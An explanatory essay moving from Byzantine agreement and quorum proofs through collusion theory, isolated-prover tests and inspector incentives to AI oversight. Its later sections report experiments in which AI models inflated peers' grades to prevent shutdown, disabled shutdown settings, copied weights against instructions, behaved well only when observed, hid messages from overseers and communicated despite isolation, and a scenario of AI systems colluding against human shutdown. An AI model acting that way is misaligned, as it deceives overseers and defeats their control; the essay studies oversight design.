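Take a commander and two lieutenants, with at most one traitor among them. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack". She asks lieutenant 2 what the commander told him, and he answers "retreat". She knows that somebody is lying, but there are two possibilities:

- The commander is loyal and ordered both lieutenants to attack, and lieutenant 2 is lying. IC2 then requires lieutenant 1 to attack.
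- The commander is the traitor. He ordered her to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat, and lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

She sees the same messages in both cases, so she must attack in both. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever lieutenant 1 reports. So if the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

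Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of this argument because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The argument covers only one exchange of messages, for example, and the generals might do better if they questioned one another for longer.

A rigorous proof had appeared in 1980, and Fischer, Lynch and Merritt (1986), in *Easy Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Consensus Problems*, found a much simpler one. We can adapt it to the generals as follows. Suppose somebody has written programs for a commander and two lieutenants that survive any one traitor. Make two copies of each program, and give one commander the order "attack" and the other the order "retreat". Then connect the six programs in a ring:

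attacking commander – lieutenant 1 – lieutenant 2 – retreating commander – copy of lieutenant 1 – copy of lieutenant 2 – back to the attacking commander

Each program has one neighbour in each of the roles it expects, so it cannot tell that it is in a ring of six instead of a group of three. All six follow their instructions. But each pair of neighbours sees exactly what it would see in some group of three with a traitor:

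| Neighbours in the ring | Group of three that looks the same to them | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking commander and lieutenant 1 | Lieutenant 2 is the traitor | Lieutenant 1 attacks, by IC2 |
| Lieutenant 2 and retreating commander | Lieutenant 1 is the traitor | Lieutenant 2 retreats, by IC2 |
| Lieutenant 1 and lieutenant 2 | The commander is the traitor | Both do the same, by IC1 |

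The three results contradict one another, so no such programs exist. In each group of three, the traitor can produce the necessary lies by running the ring's other four programs himself. He can do this for any number of messages, so longer questioning does not help.

### From three generals to any number

The limit for larger groups follows from the limit for three. Suppose some procedure let six governors reach agreement even if two of them were traitors. Three generals could then use it by each running the programs of two governors. If one general were a traitor, at most two governors would be, so the generals would still reach agreement. But three generals cannot reach agreement when one is a traitor, so the procedure cannot exist. The same argument shows that no group of n members can be sure of reaching agreement with f traitors among them when n is at most 3f.

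Requiring only approximate agreement does not help. Suppose the commander names an attack time, and loyal lieutenants need only attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of his time. Lamport and colleagues show that three generals who could manage this could also solve the original problem. The commander would send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who settled on a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one who settled on 1:50 or later would retreat. Anyone in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other was also undecided.

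The network also has to be well connected. Fischer and colleagues prove that no solution exists if removing 2f or fewer members can cut the rest off from one another.

### Four generals

With four generals, one traitor is no longer enough to prevent agreement. Lamport and colleagues call the procedure OM(1), for "oral messages":

1. The commander sends an order to each of the three lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant tells the other two which order she received.
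3. Each lieutenant obeys the majority of her three reports, counting the commander's own message to her as one. If there is no majority, she retreats.

Suppose lieutenant 3 is the traitor. The commander orders an attack, and lieutenant 3 tells the others that his order was to retreat. Lieutenants 1 and 2 each have two reports of "attack" and one of "retreat", so both attack, as the commander ordered.

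Suppose the commander is the traitor. He sends "attack" to lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to lieutenant 2. All three pass on their orders truthfully, so they all hold the same three reports and attack. If the commander instead sent three different orders, such as "attack", "retreat" and "wait", nobody would find a majority, and all three would retreat.

Lieutenant 1 does not learn who lied. She receives the same reports whether the commander sent "retreat" only to lieutenant 2 or the commander is loyal and lieutenant 2 made that order up. But attacking is right in both cases, whereas with three generals she had no safe choice.

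For larger f, each lieutenant passes on her order by acting as the commander in a smaller version of the procedure, designed for f − 1 traitors. This works for any group of at least 3f + 1 members, so ten governors can survive three traitors. A single order among ten generals takes 3,609 messages. Later methods need far fewer, but Michael Fischer and Nancy Lynch proved that none can guarantee agreement in fewer than f + 1 rounds.

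### Why a quorum is two thirds

Many modern systems collect votes until they have a quorum, a set of members whose joint approval is enough for a decision. If at most f of n = 3f + 1 members are faulty, a quorum is 2f + 1. Two quorums have 4f + 2 places between them, but there are only 3f + 1 members, so the quorums share at least f + 1 members. At least one of these shared members is honest. She votes only once on each question, so two quorums cannot approve opposite decisions.

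For the ten governors, a quorum is seven, and any two quorums share at least four governors. A simple majority of six would not be safe. Suppose three honest governors want the gate open, four want it shut, and three are liars. The liars tell the first three that they vote to open and the other four that they vote to shut. The first three then count six votes for opening, and the other four count seven for shutting. Both decisions would pass if six votes were enough, but only shutting passes if a decision takes seven.

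The group can't require more than seven votes either, because three faulty members may never vote. In general, a group can wait for only n − f votes, and two sets of that size share at least n − 2f members. This overlap must be larger than f to guarantee that it contains an honest member, so n must be larger than 3f.

### Signed orders

Unsigned messages let a lieutenant misreport the commander's order. Lamport and colleagues therefore consider a fourth assumption, A4, that the generals sign their messages and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature. Three generals can then survive one traitor:

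1. The commander signs his order and sends it to both lieutenants.
2. Each lieutenant forwards the signed order to the other.
3. A lieutenant who has seen only one order obeys it. A lieutenant who has seen two different ones retreats.

A traitorous lieutenant cannot forge a loyal commander's signature on an order to retreat, so the other lieutenant sees only "attack". If a traitorous commander signs both orders, both lieutenants see them and retreat, and the two signed orders prove that he is the traitor.

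The ring proof fails for the same reason. When lieutenant 2 is the traitor, he would have to imitate a commander who signed "retreat", but the only real commander is loyal and signed "attack".

When there are more traitors, they might hold back a signed order and show it to one loyal lieutenant too late for her to pass it on. To prevent this, the procedure lasts f + 1 rounds, and each lieutenant adds her signature before forwarding an order. In the last round, a lieutenant accepts an order only if it carries the signatures of the commander and f lieutenants. A loyal commander signs only one order, so if there are conflicting orders, the commander is a traitor and at most f − 1 of the lieutenants are. At least one of the f lieutenants who signed is therefore loyal, and she has already sent the order to everyone else.

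The procedure works for any number of traitors, though with fewer than two loyal generals there is nothing to agree on. Danny Dolev and Raymond Strong published a more efficient version in 1983. *Accountable Liveness* (Lewis-Pye, Roughgarden and colleagues, 2025) reports that some variants keep a group making progress even if almost all its members are adversarial.

The improvement depends on an outside anchor, since each general must already have the others' genuine public keys.

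### When nobody knows how long to wait

The signed procedure also relies on A3, because a lieutenant has to know at the end of the last round that no more orders are on the way. On the internet, message delays have no known upper limit.

In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer studied systems between the two extremes. In a partially synchronous system, either delays have a limit that nobody knows, or a known limit holds only after some unknown moment. They proved that such a group needs 3f + 1 members to survive f traitors, even if members sign their messages.

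The reason is similar to a case that Dwork and colleagues describe, in which slow messages make two groups look dead to each other. Suppose nine governors are meant to survive three traitors. Three live upstream of the dam, three live downstream, and three work at the dam. Consider three situations:

- The downstream governors have crashed, and the other six want the gate open. They cannot wait forever for colleagues who may never answer, so they eventually decide to open it.
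- The upstream governors have crashed, and the other six want the gate shut. They eventually decide to shut it.
- Nobody has crashed, but messages between upstream and downstream are very slow. The three at the dam are traitors, who act towards the upstream governors as in the first situation and towards the downstream governors as in the second. The upstream governors decide to open the gate and the downstream governors decide to shut it.

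The traitors signed contradictory votes with their own keys, so they didn't have to forge anything. The honest governors will discover this once the two sides compare messages. They could wait for that comparison before deciding if message delays had a known maximum. Without one, they have to decide before the evidence reaches them, so signatures cannot lift the one-third limit on traitors.

In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if message delays have no limit, no procedure without random choices can guarantee a decision, even if every member is honest and at most one may crash. Part of the proof starts with ten governors who all want the gate shut and changes their votes one at a time until all want it open. If the votes alone fixed the outcome, some single governor's change would flip it. But if she crashed before sending anything, the others could not tell how she would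 have voted, and would have to decide the same way in both cases. So for some set of starting votes, the outcome depends on which messages arrive and when. The rest of the proof shows that badly timed delays can then keep the group undecided forever. Procedures with random choices can finish with probability 1, although nobody can say by when.

| Setting | Members needed to survive f faults | Faults that ten can survive | Who proved it |
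|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned messages, known limit on delays | 3f + 1 | 3 | Lamport and colleagues |
| Signed messages, known limit on delays | f + 2 | 8 | Lamport and colleagues; Dolev and Strong |
| Signed messages, uncertain delays | 3f + 1 | 3 | Dwork and colleagues |
| Members who may crash but never lie, uncertain delays | 2f + 1 | 4 | Dwork and colleagues |
| No limit on delays, no random choices | No number is enough, even for one crash | 0 | Fischer, Lynch and Paterson |

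### What agreement leaves out

The eight in the table offers less protection than it seems to, because if eight of the ten governors are traitors, the two honest ones will agree on the list of votes, but eight of those votes will be the traitors'.

Even a few traitors can decide a close vote. Suppose four honest governors want the gate shut, three other honest governors want it open, and three traitors vote to open it. Opening wins by six to four. Lamport and colleagues accept this outcome because neither decision can be called bad when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided. That standard seems too lenient for a dam, where opening the gate may flood the town however close the vote was.

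Agreement also doesn't guarantee truth. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their procedures can only ensure that every working processor uses the same one. If the dam's only water gauge is stuck at "normal", ten honest governors will agree that the level is normal. They need several gauges, as well as an agreement procedure to ensure that everyone uses the same readings.

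The members have to assume the number f and cannot check it, because a traitor who follows the rules until the decisive vote sends the same messages as an honest member until then. Detected lies can show that the group has at least a certain number of traitors, but not that it has no more. A limit on their number has to come from elsewhere, such as background checks or the failure rates of the hardware. If each governor has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the others, the chance that more than three of the ten are faulty is about 1.3%. That figure does not hold if the governors share a flaw or if one person controls several of them.

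The theorems also don't guarantee a gradual decline once there are too many liars. Suppose four of the ten governors are liars, one more than the group can survive, and the six honest governors split evenly on whether to open the gate. The liars send signed votes to open it to the three who favor opening it, and signed votes to shut it to the other three. Each side now has seven validly signed votes, and the group has made two opposite decisions.

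### Naming the liars afterwards

The same signed votes can prove who lied. When the two sides compare their records, they find four governors who signed conflicting votes. With n = 3f + 1, any two conflicting quorums in the same round expose at least f + 1 liars, and an outsider can check the signatures without trusting anyone in the group.

*BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines which real protocols leave such evidence. The answer is less obvious when the conflicting decisions come from different rounds, because an honest member may sometimes change her vote. In PBFT, a well-known protocol from 1999, she can do so if a new leader shows her signed reports from 2f + 1 members indicating that the earlier proposal did not win. If it did win, some members must have lied, and comparing the reports with the winning votes exposes at least f + 1 members who signed both.

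Small details make a large difference. Sheng and colleagues compared three versions of HotStuff, a later protocol, which are equally secure as long as there are no more than f traitors:

- If each vote includes the number of the earlier round that justified it, the records of one honest member are enough to convict f + 1 traitors.
- If each vote includes only a hash of the justification, convicting them may take the records of f + 1 honest members.
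- If the vote includes neither, an investigator can convict at most one traitor.

In a version of PBFT that authenticates votes without signatures, an investigator can't prove that any particular member cheated. The sender and receiver of a vote share a secret key, and either of them can use it to compute the code that authenticates the vote. The receiver knows she didn't write the vote, so she can conclude that the sender did, but she can't use the code to prove this to anyone else.

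The evidence from PBFT also becomes useless when there are more than 2f traitors, because they can then form a quorum on their own and fabricate a record that would have entitled honest members to change their votes. An investigator who sees that a member voted both ways can no longer tell whether she is guilty. Other protocols avoid this limit, and *Accountable Liveness* notes that suitable designs can identify culprits even if all but two members are adversarial.

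Groups that can survive more traitors may leave evidence against fewer of them. Suppose messages arrive on time and eleven governors use a procedure that survives five traitors. If any five are silent, the other six must still be able to decide. Suppose one governor works with two groups of five, helping one decide to open the gate and the other to shut it. Each group claims that it heard nothing from the other. An investigator can prove the guilt of the governor who signed both records, but cannot tell which group of five ignored the other. Sheng and colleagues prove that when n members can survive f traitors, no procedure of this kind can guarantee more than n − 2f convictions, which is the smallest overlap between two sets of n − f members. The limit is one conviction for these eleven governors, and four for ten governors who can survive only three traitors.

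Protocols that tolerate only crashes can fail if a single member lies. Raft and Paxos are the most widely used of these protocols. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) modifies both so that an audit can identify at least one culprit, with proof, after a conflicting decision.

### Traitors who say nothing

Traitors can also stop a group from deciding by staying silent, which leaves no signed message as evidence against them. *Accountable Liveness* examines when the group can still identify them if messages may be late during at most a fraction x of any sufficiently long period. For protocols with the usual one-third tolerance, the group can identify culprits if and only if x is below one half and the traitors are a minority.

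The method divides time into rounds, and a member who sees no progress in a round blames some of the others. When messages arrive on time, honest members never blame each other. If a round with timely messages fails despite having an honest leader, every honest member blames the same traitors, who make up at least a third of the group. Nobody knows for certain which rounds had timely messages, but most did, so an investigator can compare the accusations and identify members who must be guilty. If most members were traitors, they could accuse honest members just as convincingly.

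A careful traitor can send messages to most of the group and ignore only a few members. Suppose three of the ten governors complain that a colleague never sends them anything, and he insists that he does. Either he is lying or the three are traitors framing him, and nobody else can tell which. *Vigil* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a lone traitor who is silent towards no more than f honest members can never be distinguished from an honest member.

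In their protocol, members publish signed lists of the votes they have received. At its strictest setting, a traitor who ignores more than f honest members will face accusations from more than half the group, the threshold for conviction. A lower threshold would endanger honest members, because their messages can get lost too. In experiments with 2% of messages lost, convicting on f + 1 accusations would have convicted 91.2% of the honest members, compared with 0.002% under the majority rule. The majority rule also lets a dishonest majority convict anyone.

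### Continuing without them

A group with proof of guilt can expel the traitors and carry on. *Beyond Optimal Fault-Tolerance* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2025) calculates the limits of this for protocols that normally tolerate traitors in just under a third of the group. Traitors who make up less than five ninths of the group can cause at most one conflicting decision, and those who make up less than two thirds can cause at most two.

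The five-ninths limit follows from the first conflict, which exposes at least a third of the group, all of them traitors. After they leave, the remaining traitors make up less than 5/9 − 1/3 = 2/9 of the original group, and at most 2/3 of the original group remains. Even in the worst case, traitors are therefore less than a third of the remaining members.

The recovery requires a limit on message delays around the time of the attack. This limit can be far longer than the usual delay, but the members must know it in advance. They must also cancel some recent decisions, going back up to twice that limit. Cancelling payments in a digital currency may be acceptable, but the governors cannot take back water they have already released from the dam.

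## When governors act together

The Byzantine limits on how many liars a group can survive already allow for conspiracy, because they let a faulty member do anything, including plan with the other faulty members. If ten governors can survive three traitors, they can survive three who coordinate their lies.

Collusion is dangerous because it can corrupt governors who would otherwise have been honest. If the three traitors bribe a fourth governor, the group has one more traitor than it can tolerate and may make two opposite decisions about the gate. So f has to include everyone who could be recruited, as well as those already corrupt. The Byzantine model can't be used to estimate this number, because in it each member either always follows the rules or might do anything, while many real governors follow the rules only as long as breaking them doesn't benefit them.

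### Conspirators who want to gain

Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, added self-interested members to the model. In their version, up to k members may form a coalition for profit, and up to t others may do anything, whether from malice, a fault or unusual wishes. A set of rules is (k, t)-robust if it meets two conditions:

- The t unpredictable members can't make those who follow the rules worse off.
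- No member of a coalition of up to k can gain from the coalition's breaking the rules, whatever the t unpredictable members do.

Such rules are easier to design with a mediator, a trusted party who collects everyone's private information and tells each member what to do. Abraham and colleagues proved that the members can replace the mediator by talking privately among themselves if the rules are (k, t)-robust with a mediator and n is greater than 3k + 3t. For ten governors and t = 1, this allows k = 2, so the group can tolerate one unpredictable governor and two who conspire for profit.

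That is still only three governors in total, the same as the Byzantine limit. The group can survive more conspirators if it can use their self-interest against them. Suppose the dam's gate needs a code, and each of the ten governors holds a piece that is useless without the other nine. If they all agree to reveal their pieces, one of them can withhold his, collect the rest and be the only one who knows the code. He will cheat if this is worth 16 to him, while sharing the code is worth 10 and not getting it is worth 0.

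The remedy is to make attempts to cheat fail often. The governors exchange pieces in rounds, with new pieces each time. In each round, the pieces contain the real code with probability α and are otherwise worthless, and nobody can tell which until all ten are together. If anyone holds back a piece, the others stop for good. With α = 1/2, a cheat gets 16 half the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 8, which is less than the 10 he would get by cooperating. Cheating is no better than cooperating as long as α is at most 10/16. A coalition of nine faces the same choice if its members value the outcomes in the same way. With cryptography, the governors can produce the pieces jointly, without a mediator.

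Here the threat to stop serves as a punishment, a response that leaves the conspirators worse off than if they had followed the rules. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, list what different kinds of help make possible. In the last three rows below, members might still gain by cheating, but the designer can make that gain as small as she likes.

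| What the group has | Condition | Largest k for ten governors if t = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Private channels | n > 3k + 3t | 2 |
| Private channels, known preferences and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 3 |
| A way to broadcast to everyone at once | n > 2k + 2t | 3 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 6 |
| Cryptography and public keys that everyone already knows | n > k + t | 8 |

They also prove that a group in the second row can't, in general, set a maximum number of rounds in advance. If everyone knows when the talks must end, the threat to end them eventually loses its force. These results assume that messages arrive on schedule, though *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (2018) extends the approach to messages that may be late.

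The theorems don't make a bad set of rules robust. Suppose the governors want to know only whether the number of yes votes is odd or even. A governor who lies about his vote gives everyone else the wrong answer but can reverse it to get the right one himself, and even a trusted mediator can't prevent this. The designer also has to guess k, just as she had to guess f. Abraham and colleagues concede that their results shift trust from the mediator to the channels and the public keys.

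Coalitions become more dangerous when their members can talk. In a simplified version of an example from the 2007 paper, one governor sees the result of a coin toss and another, who does not see it, may bet on it. Both governors gain 5 if the bet is correct, lose 5 if it is wrong, and gain 1 if the second declines to bet. If they can only agree on a plan beforehand, betting earns them nothing on average, so the second declines. If the first can send the second a single message after the toss, they each gain 5 every time.

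### Questioning witnesses separately

Police question suspects in separate rooms so that they can't coordinate their answers. In 1988 Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson applied the idea to interactive proofs. They gave the checker two all-powerful provers instead of one. The provers can agree on any plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin.

Suppose the provers claim that they can colour the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The checker repeats the following test:

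1. She picks a line at random and asks the first prover for the colours of both its ends.
2. She picks one of the two ends at random and asks the second prover for its colour.
3. She accepts if the first prover gave two different colours and the second prover's answer matches the first's.

If the claim is true, the provers can agree on a colouring beforehand and will always pass. A network of four points with a line between every pair has six lines. Three colours are not enough for this network, so provers who claim they are must be lying.

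In any round, the second prover has an answer ready for each point. With four points and only three colours, at least two points must get the same colour. The checker picks a line between two such points with probability at least 1/6. The first prover must give different colours for its ends, so at least one of his answers disagrees with the second prover's. The checker asks the second prover about that end with probability at least 1/2. She therefore catches the liars with probability at least 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12 in each round. They survive 100 rounds with probability at most (11/12)¹⁰⁰, less than 0.02%. Random answers don't help them, because the bound holds for every set of answers they might give.

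Provers who can talk during the test are never caught, because the first can tell the second which line the checker chose and they can agree on two different colours for its ends. A single prover who answers both questions can also choose two different colours.

With one prover, a checker can verify exactly the claims in PSPACE. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund proved that isolated provers extend this to NEXP, a result written as MIP = NEXP. NEXP contains the claims that, when true, have a proof a computer could check in time that grows exponentially with the claim's length. One example is the claim that three colours are enough for a network of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ points described by a short program. NEXP includes all of PSPACE, and most researchers believe it is larger, though nobody has proved this.

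The simple test would not work on such a network, because the checker would almost never pick the one bad line. Babai and colleagues had the provers encode the colouring as a polynomial, so that a single error would affect many of the answers.

The proof assumes that the provers are isolated. The checker can't confirm this from their answers, since provers who talk can give the same answers as honest ones. She has to know it some other way, for example because she locked the doors herself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had exchanged messages although their operator meant to isolate them. Even a channel that the overseer reads may not be safe. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites studies in which language models hid messages in ordinary text so that an overseer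 could not detect them.

### Paying the inspector

An inspector can't avoid contact with the people he inspects. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole studied supervisors who collude with those they supervise. In his model, the supervisor sometimes finds proof of how hard a job was, and he can hide that proof but can't forge it.

Suppose a repair to the dam costs a contractor 60 if the damage is slight and 90 if it is severe, and only he knows which. The owner needs the repair in any case, so she has to offer 90. If her inspector proves that the damage is slight, she can pay 60 instead. The contractor would pay the inspector up to 30 to hide the proof. To prevent this, the owner must reward the inspector with at least 30 for producing it, which is everything the proof saves her. She can recover some of that by lowering his regular salary, but an inspector who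 dislikes an uncertain income will want compensation. In Tirole's model, a corruptible supervisor can still be worth hiring, though he is worth less than an honest one.

The inspector needs no such reward for reporting proof that the damage is severe, because the contractor wants the owner to see that proof. Without the right rewards, a corruptible inspector therefore errs in the contractor's favour. The reward must also match what the contractor stands to gain, which may be more than the owner can afford.

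Even an inspector who takes no bribes may not bother to inspect. If the contractors behave well, a careful inspector nearly always reports that all is well, and one who stays at home can send the same reports. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012), David Rahman proposed that the owner occasionally ask a contractor, in secret, to break the rules, and pay the inspector for reporting it.

Suppose an inspection takes effort that the inspector values at 1, and the owner plants a violation in 5% of jobs. Any reward above 20 for finding a planted violation makes it worthwhile to inspect every job, since 5% of 20 is 1. If the reward is just above 20, the owner pays on average only slightly more per job than the inspector's effort is worth. The inspector has to back his reports with evidence, or he could report a violation every time without looking. Airport authorities do something similar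 when they send testers through security with fake weapons.

Planting violations makes the indistinguishability argument work in the overseer's favor. If the inspector can't tell a planted violation from a real one, he has to treat both the same way. The scheme fails if the worker warns him, or if a contractor offers him a bribe, which reveals that the violation is real. The owner could deal with the second problem by having some of her testers offer bribes too.

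She can also set the conspirators against one another. Many competition authorities give immunity to the first member of a cartel who confesses. Idowu and colleagues describe a case against European truck makers in which MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the others paid €2.93 billion between them. The researchers propose similar rules for AI agents, with rewards for the first to report a collusive plan.

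They also point out that investigators may be unable to establish which agent is responsible for a pattern of behaviour that emerged during training, and that a developer could escape a ban on a model by changing it slightly and releasing it under another name.

### Cooperation without messages

Programs can collude without making an agreement, which leaves them no agreement to confess. Idowu and colleagues cite a 2020 simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which pricing programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price. The programs never communicated, though in such markets each can see what the others charge. In a later simulation by Chica and colleagues, collusion almost disappeared when the programs lost enough reward for charging more than the market average.

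Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate without observing each other's behaviour. Suppose two governor programs each know of a mistake by the other. If both stay silent, each scores 3. If only one reports, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. If both report, each scores 1. Reporting is better for each program whatever the other does, so an overseer who keeps them apart might expect both to report. This situation is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of two parties who would both gain from cooperation but are each tempted to betray the other.

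*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) describes a program called FairBot that reads its partner's code and looks for a proof in PA that the partner will cooperate. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. In this example, cooperating means staying silent.

It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, since each waits for a proof about the other. Löb's theorem, that a theory proves φ if it proves □φ → φ, gives the answer. Let A mean that the first program stays silent and B that the second does. PA proves each of the following lines:

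1. A ↔ □B, and B ↔ □A. This is what the two programs' code specifies.
2. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). If both statements together have a proof, each of them has one.
3. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. A and B. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

So a proof exists that both programs stay silent. Each program finds it, and both stay silent without communicating. The argument assumes that they can search for as long as they need, but a limited search also works if it is long enough.

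In an earlier scheme, a program cooperated only with exact copies of itself, so one extra space in the code would have prevented cooperation. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they have different authors and quite different code. If PA is sound, FairBot is safe from betrayal, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its partner will.

An overseer who relies on governors to report one another therefore has to keep them from reading each other's code, as well as from talking. The test with two provers is safer because reading the first prover's code doesn't tell the second which line the checker has just asked the first about, and the bound of 1/12 holds whatever plan they share.

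Nobody knows how to prove such statements about today's large AI models. But copies of one model have a simpler way to coordinate, because each can expect the others to reason as it does.

### Would advanced AI systems always collude?

Many researchers argue that several superintelligent systems would inevitably collude and act as one, according to Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology. If so, there would be no point in using some of them to check the others. He rejects this view in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which reprints a section of his report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argues that designers can make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested systems, and lists conditions that make it easier or harder:

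| Easier to collude | Harder to collude |
|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector can ruin the conspiracy |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals |
| Any two systems can communicate | Information flows only through a few limited channels |
| Repeated decisions that the others can observe | Single decisions that the others can barely observe |
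| All the systems know that these conditions hold | Systems lack shared knowledge of their situation |

Drexler says that designers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. Several different systems would propose answers to a question, and others would compete to find faults in them. Each would be a fixed model that answers one question at a time and keeps no data from earlier ones.

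The second row seems especially important. In a vote among ten governors, the conspirators may need to recruit only four. If any one of ten critics can expose a bad plan, the conspirators must recruit all ten. If each critic joined with probability 1/2, independently of the others, all ten would join about once in a thousand times. But relying on critics works best when a critic can prove the fault, for instance with an input that makes a program open the gate at high water. If others have to trust a critic's word, one dishonest critic can block every good plan.

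Drexler's critics reply that if twenty systems much smarter than their overseers would all gain by cooperating, they will probably find a way. They might do it by predicting one another's decisions, as FairBots do, in which case the designers could not stop them by blocking messages. Giving the systems different goals may not help. Suppose two systems each assign a value of 1 to controlling the world, and 0 to being shut down or to the other taking control. Both would rather toss a coin for control, which is worth 1/2 to each, than let humans shut them down. Only exactly opposed goals would remove this shared interest, and critics doubt that anyone knows how to train systems to have such goals.

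Copies of the same system may also collude, because a copy may see no reason to betray another. Drexler accepts that designers should treat many copies as a single source of information for some purposes. He adds that limited communication still prevents copies from coordinating on anything they have learned since they separated. Overseers can also rerun a copy from a saved state with different questions, which makes some lies riskier.

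His main answer is that he only has to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. Some people find his case convincing for large, varied groups of systems but still expect two very capable systems in a debate to collude.

The proof with two provers supports Drexler's view that greater intelligence alone does not guarantee successful collusion, because its bound of 1/12 holds even for provers with unlimited computing power. But the proof requires that the provers be truly isolated and that the claim have the right mathematical structure. "This plan for the dam is safe" lacks that structure unless somebody first defines safety precisely. Drexler gives good reasons to expect his conditions to make collusion harder, but no comparable proof that they are enough, and his critics have not proved that capable systems will always overcome them.

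### Models that protect other models

Both sides of this dispute mostly discuss systems that collude because they expect to gain. But in experiments, AI models have also protected other models without any promise of a reward. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested eight leading models. Each had to assess another AI agent, its "peer", or manage files on the peer's server. The model could read company records or a stored summary that described how well the two had worked together and gave a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. Dawn Song, who led the research, says in Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the peer.

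The experiments used six scenarios. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication of the study, describes them in detail:

- In two scenarios, the model graded the peer's work, which the researchers had designed to fail. A failing grade meant shutdown, so a model could protect the peer by inflating the grade.
- In another, the model could also edit a settings file and switch off the shutdown mechanism.
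- A fourth compared how the model graded when it believed that humans were monitoring it and when it believed they were not.
- In the last two, the peer's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, were on a server that was about to close. The instructions were to move only recent files, or to delete files to free up space. A model could disobey and copy the weights to another server.

All eight models protected their peers in some of these ways, at rates of up to 99%. They protected cooperative peers more often, but also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, sometimes refused the task openly because they considered the shutdown unethical. An overseer can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with a false grade.

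The replication covered five of the models and the effects that had been statistically significant, with at least 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The trend towards more protection for better peers reappeared in most scenarios. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Potter and colleagues also got results that differed from their original ones when they reran Gemini 3 Flash with their own unchanged set-up. The direction of the effect therefore seems more reliable than its exact size.

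The replication also replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. The four models tested did not differ significantly in how much they protected humans and AI systems. This counts against the idea that they were acting out of loyalty to other AI systems. They may tend to avoid harming colleagues, though the experiments don't establish why they acted as they did.

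Larger models were generally less protective in the one family the replication tested at several sizes, from 2 billion to 397 billion parameters, though the decline was uneven. More reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and GPT-5.2 less so. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its written reasoning included an acknowledgment of the conflict with its instructions and a justification. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, classified this reasoning and scored some of the other results, so those figures depend partly on its judgment.

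Tests on a small model, OLMo-3-7B, suggest that training can change the form of the behaviour without removing it. The rates for the four kinds of misbehaviour totalled 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points at three stages of training. Between the first stage and the last, the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A governor that behaves well only under observation would defeat Rahman's scheme if it could recognise the planted violations.

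These staged tasks don't show how often a model would protect another in ordinary use. But they do show that a governor can fail as if it were colluding, even when the system it checks has offered it nothing. The critics did not need to arrange anything with their peers, so blocking messages between them would not have solved the problem. When a model grades work, a simple precaution is not to tell it whose work it is or what a low grade will lead to, much as universities remove students' names from exam papers.

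## When governors share a cause of failure

Governors can fail together without coordinating or wanting to protect anyone, as when they all read the same stuck water gauge. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several members fail together because they share a flaw, a source or an origin.

Under the one-third limit, a group of seven governors can tolerate two faulty members. Suppose each governor is wrong 5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the water is low enough to open the gate. The chance that three or more are wrong at once depends on how correlated their errors are.

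If the errors are independent, there is a 69.83% chance that no governor is wrong, a 25.73% chance that exactly one is, and a 4.06% chance that exactly two are. The chance that three or more are wrong is about 0.38%.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a jammed gauge, makes all seven governors wrong 1% of the time. Each governor is still wrong 5% of the time overall, so the error rate q in the other 99% of cases must satisfy 0.01 + 0.99q = 0.05, which makes q about 4.04%. Three or more governors are wrong in about 0.20% of those other cases. The overall chance that three or more are wrong is therefore 1% + 0.99 × 0.20%, or about 1.2%.

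If the governors are identical copies that always give the same answer, all seven are wrong 5% of the time. The table compares these figures with those for thirteen governors, a group that can tolerate four faulty members.

| How the errors coincide | More than 2 of 7 wrong | More than 4 of 13 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.38% | 0.03% |
| A shared cause makes everyone wrong 1% of the time | 1.2% | 1.0% |
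| Identical copies | 5% | 5% |

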